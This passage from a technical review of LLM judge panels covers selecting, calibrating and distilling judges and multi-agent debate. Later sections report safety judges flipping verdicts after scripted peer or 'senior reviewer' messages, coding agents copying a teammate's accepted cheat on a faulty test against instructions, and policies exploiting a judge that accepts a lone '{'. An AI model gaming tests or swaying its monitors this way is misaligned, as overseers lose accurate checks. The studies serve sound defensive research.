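| 80% accurate, exact copy of A | 0.278 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0 | −0.722 |
| 80% accurate, error correlation 0.5 with A | 0.278 | 0.366 | 0.153 | 0.065 | −0.088 |
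| 80% accurate, independent of A | 0.278 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 66% accurate, independent of A | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The selection then runs as follows:

1. Collect every candidate's verdicts on a set of labelled items.
2. Start with the judge whose verdict is worth the most alone.
3. Calculate the gain from each remaining judge by counting how often each combination of verdicts occurs with each label.
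4. Add the judge with the largest gain, and repeat step 3 until the panel has k members.
5. To combine the verdicts, look up the pattern of votes in the labelled data and return the label that occurred more often with it.

In the experiments, the researchers calculated the gain directly from these counts, so they did not have to assume that errors are unrelated to the label.

Choosing judges by error rate can undervalue a second judge, and choosing them by information avoids this problem too. If the second judge is no more accurate than the first, adding it cannot improve the panel's yes-or-no verdict, because there is no majority when the two disagree. But their disagreements show which verdicts are doubtful, and a third judge can then settle those.

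### What greedy selection picked

The main test used 4,183 medical exam questions, each turned into one true and one false claim. Twelve models judged the claims. Four fifths of the claims were used as labelled data for choosing and combining the judges, and the rest were used for testing. The table shows the order in which two methods picked judges in one run, and each model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Place in greedy selection | Place in selection without the last term |
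|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 83.1% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.2% | 2 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 3 | – |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.3% | 4 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 72.9% | 5 | 5 |
| Claude-3.5-haiku | 70.7% | – | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66.8% | – | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0% | – | 2 |

The first four models top-k chose were all from OpenAI. The latent correlations between them were about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different developers.

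With five judges, greedy selection had an error rate of 16.3 per cent and top-k 17.0 per cent, a difference of about 12 claims in a test set of 1,673. In the run shown above, GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9 per cent, so the four extra judges seem to have added nothing with top-k and little with greedy selection. On general knowledge questions, greedy selection with six judges had an error rate of 14.1 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent for top-k and 15.0 per cent for the best model in one run. The gains were modest on film reviews, where the average latent correlation was 0.90. None of these tasks involves safety judgements.

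Selection without the last term did worse than top-k on the medical questions, levelling off at about 17.3 per cent. This method, known in statistics as maximum relevance, minimum redundancy, formalises choosing judges for their diversity. It penalises all agreement, so it favours weak judges, which agree with the panel less because they are wrong more often. In the first table, it would choose the judge that is right 66 per cent of the time over the correlated judge that is right 80 per cent of the time, although the second adds more information.

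Every method got worse with very large panels. On the general knowledge questions, using all 13 models raised the error rate to 17.1 per cent, above that of the best single model. The copula model of shared errors predicts that large panels stop improving, but not that they get worse. The cause is the lookup in step 5, which has to cover the 8,192 ways 13 judges can vote, whereas a weighted vote would have needed only 13 weights. There were only 8,000 labelled claims, so many voting patterns appeared once or never.

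### Keeping every judge

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues against selecting judges by accuracy. Li starts from a proof that an extra judge can't make the panel's probabilities worse if the developer knows exactly how the votes relate to the truth, since the developer can always ignore the new vote. Even a judge that is usually wrong is useful, because a weighted vote can reverse its verdicts.

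Li compared the full panel of judges with the most accurate three, five or ten on four benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Each benchmark had 38 to 174 judges. A weighted vote gave each panel's probability, and beta calibration then corrected it using a three-parameter curve fitted to labelled items. Li measured the results by negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and is better when lower. The full panel scored better than the top five on all four benchmarks, for example 0.006 against 0.013 on RewardBench 2.

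These scores are hard to believe. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, calibration raised the accuracy of the weighted vote from 74 to 99.9 per cent and that of a simple majority vote from 70 to 100 per cent. Calibration only adjusts the panel's combined probability, which can move the cut-off between "A is better" and "B is better" but adds no information about which verdicts are wrong. If each answer is the better one about half the time, moving the cut-off cannot correct nearly every mistake. The most likely explanation is that almost all the items had the same label, for instance because the data recorded whether a judge was right instead of which answer it chose. A calibrator could then be right almost every time by always giving the same answer, and the comparison between panels would mean little. Li also tested the method on random labels, where it failed as it should, but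 random labels are balanced, so this test would not reveal the problem.

The accuracies before calibration don't depend on this explanation, and they were higher with selection. On JudgeBench the top three judges were right 80.3 per cent of the time and the full panel 73.9 per cent. On RewardBench the figures were 95.7 and 93.6 per cent. The weighted vote assumed that the judges were independent, so it counted their shared errors many times over. A developer who uses such a rule can improve accuracy by dropping judges.

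### How many labels each combining rule needs

*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) provides better evidence on whether to keep every judge. It compares two kinds of rule on the same seven judges. An additive rule gives each judge a weight and adds up the weighted verdicts, so it requires estimating about one number per judge. A joint table, like the lookup in greedy selection, stores a separate estimate for every pattern of verdicts. Seven judges produce up to 2,187 patterns if each can answer A, B or tie, and up to 78,125 if each scores from 1 to 5.

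The measure was the mean squared difference between the panel's probability and the human label, or for summaries between the predicted and the human score. On the three benchmarks that compare two answers, always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. With the largest number of labels available, the results were:

| Benchmark | Joint table, all seven judges | Joint table, best number of judges | Additive rule, all seven judges | Additive rule, best number of judges |
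|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 0.211 | 0.203 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Arena100K (human preferences) | 0.245 | 0.233 | 0.232 | 0.232 |

In the second and fourth columns, a separate block of labels determined how many judges to use. The joint table did better with fewer judges, typically two to four, while the additive rule did just as well with all seven.

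This largely resolves the apparent conflict between the two studies. Turkmen and colleagues combined verdicts with a joint table and paid for each call, and both conditions favour a small panel. Li assumed that every verdict was already available and wanted good probabilities. A developer who has the verdicts and enough labels to fit the weights has little reason to drop a judge. When each call costs money, the developer still has to choose, and the results on the medical questions suggest choosing strong judges with different errors.

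Training falls between these two cases. Multiplying all rewards by a constant does not change the result of the advantage formula in the first section. Calibration with a rising curve changes the spacing between rewards but not the order of the outputs. An extra judge therefore helps training most if it improves the ranking of outputs for the same prompt.

The additive rule also needed far fewer labels. On LLMBar its error was 0.197 when fitted on 100 labels, while the joint table's was 0.204 with 300. On RewardBench it did better with 50 labels than the joint table did with 800. Across 20 combinations of benchmark and number of labels, the additive rule had the lower error in 16, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. On SummEval and Arena100K most of the differences were small.

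A joint table is worth using when the meaning of one judge's verdict depends on the others' verdicts. Zhu and colleagues built an artificial task in which the correct label depended on the combined pattern of six judges' verdicts, so no additive rule could represent it. On that task, the table's error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 with 512. On the four real benchmarks, adding terms for pairs of judges to the additive rule did not help. This is consistent with the large gains from the Ising models in an earlier section, because most of those gains came from the version with common couplings, whose best rule is itself a weighted vote. A regression fitted to labels can learn such weights directly.

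Zhu and colleagues suggest splitting the labels 1:2:1 between ranking the candidate judges, fitting the combining rule and choosing among the fitted versions. The exact split hardly matters, since other ratios changed the error by at most 0.002. Avoiding a wide search when labels are few matters more. With 16 or 64 labels in total, the researchers compared a fixed default rule with a search over all judges and rules. For comparisons between answers, the default was a vote weighted by each judge's measured accuracy. The default had a clearly lower error than the search in six of eight cases, tied in one and had a higher error in one.

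Adding a strong judge to the candidate pool can reduce error about as much as changing the combining rule. On LLMBar, adding DeepSeek V4 Flash to a pool of six smaller judges lowered the joint table's error from 0.226 to 0.204, and switching to an additive rule lowered it by a similar amount.

Zhu and colleagues also ran one safety test, on 300 labelled responses from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to get harmful output from models. The best single judge was right 85 per cent of the time. The selected panels had 4.5 judges on average and an error of 0.115. A judge that is right 85 per cent of the time and always reports 85 per cent confidence would have an error of 0.128, so the panels probably helped a little. With all seven judges and 96 labels for fitting, 21 per cent of the test responses produced a pattern of verdicts that did not occur in the fitting data. The test covered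 only joint tables, so it does not show whether an additive rule would also have been better on safety judgements.

### Separating quality from length and style

Weights fitted to labels can correct a shared bias only if some judges have less of it than others. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to correct shared bias without labels. They assume that the judges' scores reflect both the true quality of an output and a few confounders, such as its length or style, that influence several judges at once. An ordinary average of the scores mixes quality with these confounders.

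CARE looks for the hidden factors in the pattern of correlations between judges. For continuous scores it works like this:

1. Calculate the inverse of the matrix of covariances between the judges' scores. Its entries show which judges are related after taking all the others into account.
2. Split this matrix into a sparse part, which holds direct links between particular judges, and a part built from a few factors that affect many judges.
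3. Take the strongest factor as quality and treat the rest as confounders.
4. Score each output with weights based on how strongly each judge reflects the quality factor.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a second version of CARE divides the judges into three groups whose verdicts are independent once the hidden factors are fixed, and recovers those factors from how the groups' verdicts vary together. Across 12 public benchmarks, CARE reduced the error of the combined scores by 26.8 per cent in the best case.

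Most of the risk is in step 3. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the strongest factor is length, and CARE gives the most weight to the judges most biased towards length. In safety judgements, the strongest factor might be whether an output contains alarming words. When this is a concern, Zhao and colleagues suggest either using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor or preferring factors that affect all judges evenly. The second option wouldn't help against a bias that all the judges share equally, because of the limit Afrin and Shihab proved for shared errors.

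An earlier version of CARE, *From Many Voices to One*, added judges written as ordinary programs, which take little compute to run. A program that measures length has a known bias, so including it could help distinguish length from quality.

### The cost of judging a training run

A modest reinforcement learning run might have 120 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt. That makes 30,720 outputs to judge, or 153,600 verdicts with a panel of five. If the judges compare every pair of outputs for the same prompt, as in the example in the first section, one judge makes 107,520 comparisons and a panel of five makes 537,600.

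The cost of this depends mainly on the length of the outputs. At a tenth of a cent per verdict, the price given in the first section for labelling hate speech, one judge would cost about $31 for the 30,720 outputs and five would cost $154. For a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, with more than five million answers, one judge would cost about $5,300 and five about $27,000. The records of agents that take many steps are much longer than a hateful comment, so each verdict on them costs more.

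A majority vote of three judges can use fewer calls without changing the result, because the third judge matters only if the first two disagree. If they disagree on 20 per cent of outputs, the panel needs 2.2 calls per output on average instead of 3. This doesn't work for a mean, because every score affects it.

In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use a small labelled sample to sort judges into three roles. Copies add no information beyond what the rest of the panel provides, complements improve the panel overall, and specialists help only on certain kinds of item. A developer can then drop the copies and call each specialist only where it helps. The developer can also use the method to decide whether to stop after one strong judge or keep a broad panel, where the reduction in error justifies running more judges. The tests included safety data.

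When a judge's scores vary between repeated queries, a developer can also use more queries on the outputs whose scores vary most. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives an example: scores for an answer to "What is 2 + 2?" might have a variance of 0.0001, and scores for an answer about effective leadership a variance of 10. The paper's goal is to minimise the largest error in any output's score. If a single score has variance σ², the mean of n scores has variance σ²/n, so the number of queries for each output should be proportional to σ². Suppose two outputs have variances of 4 and 1, and the developer can make ten queries. Five queries for each would give means with variances of 0.8 and 0.2, while eight for the first and two for the second would give both means a variance of 0.5.

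*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds judges with different prices. It weights each score by the inverse of its variance, and because the variances aren't known beforehand, its algorithm estimates them as it goes. The algorithm beat an even split of the budget on HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers. The method assumes that all scores are independent and correct on average. A budget B buys B/c queries from a judge with price c and score variance σ², and under these assumptions the mean of those scores has a variance of cσ²/B. The best choice for each output is therefore to query only the judge with the lowest product of price and variance, as often as the budget allows.

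If judges had no biases, repeated queries to the best-value judge could replace a panel. Lee and colleagues' method can reduce the effect of random noise in a safety panel, but it can't identify which judges' biases offset one another.

### Replacing the panel with one judge

A developer can also run the panel once, on a fixed set of outputs, and train a small model to reproduce its verdicts. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) does this with Weaver, a method that combines many imperfect judges and reward models into one probability that an answer is correct. A model with 400 million parameters learned to predict this probability from the question and answer alone. On difficult science questions, it kept 98.2 per cent of the full panel's performance. The computation for judging 100 answers fell by 97 per cent, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic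 operations). The paper gives the reduction as 99.97 per cent, which doesn't match these two figures.

In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge to reproduce a panel's reasoning as well as its verdict. Several large models first judged 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers, discussed their disagreements and, if necessary, left the decision to a final judge. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human rater's. They trained the small judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, to write every speaker's part in such a discussion, then improved it with reinforcement learning.

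| | Original panel | JudgePanel | Same model before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 260 billion | 14 billion | 14 billion |
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 94.5% | 91.3% | 86.2% |
| Time for 100 judgements | 2.9 minutes | 1.5 minutes | not given |

JudgePanel recovered about three fifths of the difference between the untrained model and the panel. It saved less time than its size suggests, because it has to write the whole discussion. Training on discussions also worked better than training on independent opinions with a majority vote. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy on RewardBench was 89.5 per cent with discussions and 88.5 per cent with independent opinions. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences between answers, it was 83.8 and 78.6 per cent respectively.

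Qian and colleagues removed discussions that ended in a wrong verdict, which requires human labels. Without this filter, a small judge would learn the panel's shared errors. A developer who uses the small judge can also no longer look for split votes unless it learns to predict how much the panel disagrees, as Weaver's probabilities allow to some extent. RewardBench and RM-Bench both include safety comparisons, but the JudgePanel results combine them with the other categories. Neither study tested the small judge on outputs from a policy training against it. Those outputs change during training, so a developer would need to keep comparing the small judge with the full panel on fresh samples.

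### A worked selection

In this invented example, a developer has 200 outputs with careful human labels, 100 of them unsafe, and wants a panel of three judges from four candidates. Judge A is wrong on 25 outputs, B on 26, C on 32 and D on 36. Top-k would choose A, B and C.

The next step is to count shared errors. A and B are both wrong on 20 outputs, A and D on 13, and each of the other four pairs on 14. This gives an error correlation of 0.75 between A and B and between 0.29 and 0.41 for the other pairs, similar to the correlations measured between real judges from different families. For three judges, the number of outputs on which the majority is wrong is

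(sum of the three pair counts) − 2 × (number on which all three are wrong).

The subtraction is necessary because an output that all three judges get wrong appears in all three pair counts.

| Panel | Sum of pair counts | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48 | 12 | 24 |
| A, B, D | 47 | 11 | 25 |
| A, C, D | 41 | 10 | 21 |
| B, C, D | 42 | 10 | 22 |

The three most accurate judges, A, B and C, together make only one error fewer than A alone. Replacing B with D, the least accurate candidate, removes three more errors. Greedy selection also chooses A, C and D if the developer ignores the difference between false alarms and misses. Once A is on the panel, C adds 0.055 bits of information, D adds 0.053 and B adds 0.029. Once C has joined A, D adds 0.035 bits and B adds 0.016. All four candidates are wrong together on nine outputs, so none of these panels can correct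 those errors.

For a safety panel, the developer should then count misses and false alarms separately. Suppose A, B and C together miss 10 of the 100 unsafe outputs and raise 14 false alarms on the 100 safe ones, while A, C and D miss 13 and raise 8 false alarms. If one output in ten is unsafe during training, then for every 1,000 outputs the first panel has 10 misses and 126 false alarms, and the second has 13 misses and 72 false alarms. The second panel has 54 fewer false alarms and three more misses, so it is the better choice unless a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm.

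Two hundred labels are too few to be confident in this result, because the two panels disagree on only 11 outputs. On the eight safe ones, the panel of A, C and D is right seven times, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 per cent of the time. On the three unsafe ones, the panel of A, B and C is right every time, and chance alone would make one panel or the other right on all three a quarter of the time. The developer also picked the best of four panels using the same data, which makes the winner look better than it is.

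A second sample can help the developer choose between the panels with little extra labelling. When both panels give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so only the outputs on which they disagree affect the comparison. The developer can run the four judges on 2,000 new outputs from the policy and send human raters only those on which the panels disagree. At the rates above, there would be about 150 of these, but only about six would be unsafe. That is too few to compare how often the panels miss unsafe outputs, so the developer also has to add outputs that are likely to be unsafe, for example from prompts designed to elicit harm.

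## Experiments in which judges see one another's opinions

The panels described so far mostly vote without any contact between the judges. In a discussion, each judge first reaches its own verdict, then reads the others' verdicts, usually with their reasons, and may revise its own. After one or more such rounds, the panel votes on the revised verdicts. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, even when no agent has to defend a particular side.

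Voting cannot correct a mistake that every judge makes, but discussion might if one judge notices a fact that makes the others reconsider. Discussion might also spread one judge's mistake to the rest of the panel.

### Discussion compared with a plain vote

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) inspired much of the hope that discussion improves answers. Three copies of ChatGPT answered a question, read one another's answers and answered again. On arithmetic, one copy was right 67 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three 69 per cent and the discussion 82 per cent. On school mathematics the figures were 77, 81 and 85 per cent. Sometimes every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, so discussion can correct a shared error, at least in mathematics. Du and colleagues also found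 the agents rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, traced part of this advantage to a program that misread some correct answers, which hurt the vote more than the discussion. They gave school mathematics problems to five copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B. With the earlier method of extracting answers, discussion scored 75 per cent and the vote 67 per cent. When the agents had to write their final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 89 per cent and the vote 94 per cent.

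They then compared the two approaches on seven tasks:

| Model (five copies) | One agent | Vote without discussion | Best form of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Qwen's gap between voting and discussion comes entirely from 100 arithmetic questions. On the other six tasks, the vote averaged 73.2 per cent and the discussion 73.4. One of these tasks was choosing the more helpful and less harmful of two responses, which is close to the labelling developers need for training. But both small models scored near the 50 per cent expected from guessing, with or without discussion. Three GPT-4 agents reached 56.1 per cent with a vote and 54.6 to 55.8 per cent after discussion.

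Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why discussion adds so little. An agent's belief consists of a weight a for the right answer and a weight b for the wrong ones, and it answers correctly with probability p = a / (a + b). In each round it sees n answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. If c of the answers are right, then

new p = (a + c) / (a + b + n).

Suppose the agents that an agent hears are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Then the expected value of c is np, and because a = p(a + b), the expected new p equals the old one, which makes the process a martingale. A single discussion can still move the agent towards the truth or away from it.

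For example, five agents with weights of 3 and 2 are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time. If four of the first answers are right, every agent's p rises to 0.7, and if only two are right, it falls to 0.5. Averaged over all possible first rounds, p is still 0.6. But a vote after the discussion is right only 66.7 per cent of the time, because the same first answers, which may be better or worse than average by chance, have influenced all five agents.

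The theorem applies to identical agents who all hear one another, and it assumes that they count answers without weighing reasons. The result depends mostly on this second assumption, because if a sound argument persuades no better than a bad one, discussion cannot favour the truth. The theory therefore describes agents that merely follow one another, and only experiments can show whether real agents also weigh reasons. In the tests, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed mostly flat over five rounds, as the theory predicts. On formal logic, however, discussion lowered Qwen's average accuracy from 49 to 40 per cent.

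### What discussion does to judges' biases

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion removes known biases in judges that compare chatbot answers. A judge scored two answers, a critic challenged the result, and the judge then kept or changed its verdict. The researchers repeated this with changes that should not have affected the verdict, such as swapping the order of the answers, padding one of them or adding a claim that most people preferred one, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

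Consistency fell after the first round in all nine pairings of judge and critic, on all four biases tested. Working alone, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict 82 per cent of the time when the answers swapped positions. That fell to 72 per cent after one round with a second copy of itself as critic, and did not recover after two more rounds. The measure can't fully separate bias from noise, since a discussion that changed verdicts at random would also lower consistency. The instructions also encouraged the critic to disagree.

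Two other arrangements did better. In one, another judge read several independent verdicts and chose one or wrote its own. Its consistency was typically within two points of a single judge's. In the other, the critic was a model modified to ignore the order of the answers. GPT-4o-mini was 79 per cent consistent alone, 67 per cent after one round with an ordinary copy of itself and 82 per cent after one round with the modified critic. The benefit of discussion therefore depends heavily on whether the judge's partner shares its bias.

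Discussion also did badly when judges had a reference solution to check against. In Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava's *SLMJury* (2026), panels of three small judge models marked answers as correct or incorrect and discussed them for up to five rounds. Discussion lowered accuracy in every configuration. Without discussion, the best panel's vote beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

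Discussion can also change how strict a panel is without making it better informed. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decide whether a text supported a claim, playing a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Their second-round arguments mostly repeated the first round. The panel tended to move towards the verdict favoured by the first speaker's role, and on scientific claims, changing only the speaking order shifted accuracy between 73 and 81 per cent. On one dataset, the panel rejected 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported claims than a single judge did, but accepted 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. The single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so discussion may not have caused the difference. In a safety panel, the same shift would mean fewer misses and more false alarms.

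*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measures the effect of hearing arguments separately from that of conferring with other judges. AI judges with a sound starting view were right 84 per cent of the time at first and 99 per cent after listening to a debate. They then deliberated with a human and with an AI judge whose starting view was wrong, and their accuracy fell to 88 per cent. Deliberation therefore undid most of the gain from the debate, although pairing each judge with a misled partner makes this a hard test.

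In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two different models gave each other feedback once, and in 19 of 21 settings they were more accurate than the same models working alone. The average improvement was 7 per cent. Two agents can't form a majority when they disagree, so discussion may be more useful for a pair than for a larger panel.

### Safety panels that read a wrong verdict

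*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on safety judgements. Six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters judged items from six datasets, including prompts, responses, dialogues and descriptions of everyday actions. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading six lines attributed to other people, such as "Ava: My current choice is A", where A meant unsafe. The researchers wrote all six lines to give the wrong label. All six models called the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe at first, but unsafe after reading the lines.

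A judge can change its verdict just because it is asked twice, so the six peers abstained in the control condition. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six judges flagged it.

| Condition | False alarms, average judge | False alarms, panel | Panel prediction if errors were independent | Misses, average judge | Misses, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% | – | – |
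| Six silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Six peers giving the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 22.1% | 7.7% |

Voting reduced false alarms when peers were silent, but when judges were shown the wrong label, it removed the few remaining correct verdicts, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for judges who are usually wrong. If six judges each independently raised false alarms on 87.5 per cent of harmless items, at least four would do so on 97 per cent of those items.

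The observed figure was 100 per cent because the judges flagged at uneven rates. The results for individual models suggest that five of the six flagged almost everything after the message. Since the average was 87.5 per cent, the sixth, Qwen2.5-32B, would have flagged about 25 per cent, and it could not change the outcome on its own.

This also explains why the errors looked independent. If a judge is wrong on every harmless item, its error on a particular item doesn't help predict whether the other judges erred on it. A developer who measured error correlations after the message would find almost none, even though that one message had caused nearly all the errors. The developer could detect the problem by comparing each judge's error rate with and without the message, and Hu and Qu recommend testing a panel this way before using it.

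The pattern for misses was different because most of these judges moved more easily towards "unsafe" than towards "safe". When the message contradicted a judge's verdict in the control condition, the judge switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3 per cent of the time and from "unsafe" to "safe" 16.8 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B followed almost every message in either direction, Mistral-7B followed nearly all messages towards "unsafe" but hardly any towards "safe", and Qwen2.5-32B mostly ignored both. For the panel to miss a harmful item, three judges had to call it "safe", and usually only Qwen2.5-7B switched to "safe".

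The low miss rate is therefore specific to this panel and this message. In another condition, where a single "senior reviewer" declared harmful items safe, Qwen2.5-7B reversed 99 per cent of its correct verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B 76 per cent, and gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B about a third each, while the other two models kept theirs. If these reversals were independent, at least three judges would pass about 44 per cent of the harmful items. No panel result was reported for this message, but the individual rates are high enough that a developer should test for misses too.

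Real discussions would usually be less extreme. The scripted peers were unanimous and always wrong, and they gave no reasons, whereas a real panel's first votes are often right. A single wrong peer made judges about 12 percentage points more likely to abandon a correct "safe" verdict. The control also differed from the main message in wording and length, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole message. On harmless items that they had judged correctly, GPT-3.5-turbo switched to "unsafe" every time, while the newer GPT-4.1-mini did so 8 to 20 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 12 to 58 per cent, depending on the dataset. The study included no frontier models.

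Asking a judge to think again is not a reliable repair. An instruction to think independently restored 44 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's shifted verdicts.

### A debate that improved safety judgements

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, obtained a clear improvement with a more structured exchange. Their system judges whether a response to a harmful request is unsafe:

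1. A model filters out obvious refusals.
2. It picks the five safety questions most relevant to the case and strips irrelevant text from the response.
3. A critic argues that the response is unsafe and a defender answers, for up to three rounds, with both keeping to the five questions.
4. A judge reads the exchange and gives a risk score from 1 to 10.

The researchers tested it on 11,100 human-labelled responses, which they collected by applying 12 attack methods to 11 target models. They measured agreement with the labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

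| Judge | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single judge | 0.759 | $9.03 |
| Debate, Qwen3-14B | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| JailJudge (an earlier multi-agent system), Qwen3-14B | 0.555 | $4.30 |
| ShieldGemma-9B, trained for safety classification | 0.351 | – |

The debate system came close to GPT-4o at 46 per cent of the cost. It also beat JailJudge with each of the four small models tested, and on a second dataset its kappa was 0.684 against JailJudge's 0.601. Without debate, the system scored 0.571. One round, in which each side was heard once, produced most of the improvement, raising the score to 0.696. Three rounds raised it to 0.733, and five rounds gave a slightly lower 0.722.

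These results don't show that debate beats voting, because Lin and colleagues did not compare three rounds of debate with a majority vote over three runs without it. The two would have cost about the same, since three rounds cost 3.3 times as much as none. Kappa combines false alarms and misses, so it could have improved even if one of them rose. The comparison with GPT-4o may slightly favour it, because a large gap between its score and the human score could send an item back for further human review, although the reviewers did not see the models' scores.

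The debate design avoids some of the problems in the earlier experiments. The critic and defender argue opposite sides, so they are less likely to agree too easily, and the final judge sees objections to each side's case. But the same model plays every role, so any blind spot it has can affect all of them. In a panel, the whole debate is better counted as one careful judge than as three votes.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

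Verdicts can also influence the agents whose work is under review. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents to report such problems and not to write code to fit the test. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

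Further experiments showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Agents copied it far more often when it was labelled as accepted, but most copied it even when it was labelled as rejected. When the record added that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents seem to treat the label as permission, but the code shows them a method that works even without that permission. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better when the cheat had not been labelled as accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82 per cent copied an accepted one. Models differed here too, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

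These agents were writing code, not judging it, so the experiments do not show that a judge would approve a cheat because another judge had. One experiment included an AI judge, which was the same model as the workers and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a model that cheats as a worker can still recognise cheating as a judge. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat also cheated, nearly always despite a "rejected" label, so an accurate verdict did not cancel the effect of seeing the cheat.

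A cheat that a safety panel misses may do more harm when agents can see accepted work. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The models' weights were fixed, so the results do not show what training on accepted cheats would do.

### When judges should commit to a verdict

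Judges should record a verdict before they see anyone else's. A discussion normally starts with separate verdicts anyway, so this adds almost no work. The first verdicts also preserve information that a discussion can destroy, such as how often the judges disagree and which of them make the same mistakes. The developer can go back to the first verdicts if the discussion makes the judgements worse.

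The judges in Hu and Qu's experiment first answered alone, but most later abandoned correct verdicts on harmless items. Counting their first votes would have kept the panel's false alarm rate at 21.6 per cent instead of 100. The reward should therefore come from the first verdicts by default. A developer can use the revised verdicts instead after checking on labelled outputs that they are better, counting false alarms and misses separately. The comparison should also include a plain vote that uses as many model calls as the discussion.

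The judges' contexts also have to be separate. If every judge reads the same summary, or the same claim that a senior reviewer approved an action, their verdicts can all shift in the same direction before any discussion begins. When judges have different evidence, for instance because only one has run the code, they can share the test results without their opinions.

Discussion is easiest to justify when the judges' first verdicts are split, which is when Qian and colleagues used it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) adds a moderator who decides which judge speaks next but can't see the item being judged. A moderator who could see it might form an opinion and suppress dissent by never calling on the dissenter. Discussing only split verdicts doesn't correct unanimous mistakes, so human reviewers still need to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

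Having judges vote separately may matter even more in training. If they confer first, a policy could get a bad output approved by misleading one persuasive judge rather than a majority.

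## Training experiments that reward a model with the combined score of several judges

A judge that is accurate on fixed outputs can still make a poor reward, because training moves a model towards outputs that the judge overrates. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges of mathematics answers, one 97.9 per cent accurate and the other 93.3 per cent. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the less accurate one in one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the other. Ordinary answers almost never look like that, so the flaw hardly affected measured accuracy.

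A panel of judges has the same weakness if the policy can find outputs that most of the judges overrate. Finding out whether the policy can do this requires a training run, or at least a search through many candidate outputs.

### Detecting a false improvement

A policy can raise its reward by exploiting its graders, so researchers also score its outputs with a grader it isn't trained against. In mathematics this can be an answer key. For open-ended tasks, many experiments use a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model labels pairs of answers, smaller reward models learn from those labels, and the policy trains against the smaller models. If the smaller models' scores keep rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting them. Using a gold model makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but it treats that model's mistakes as the truth.

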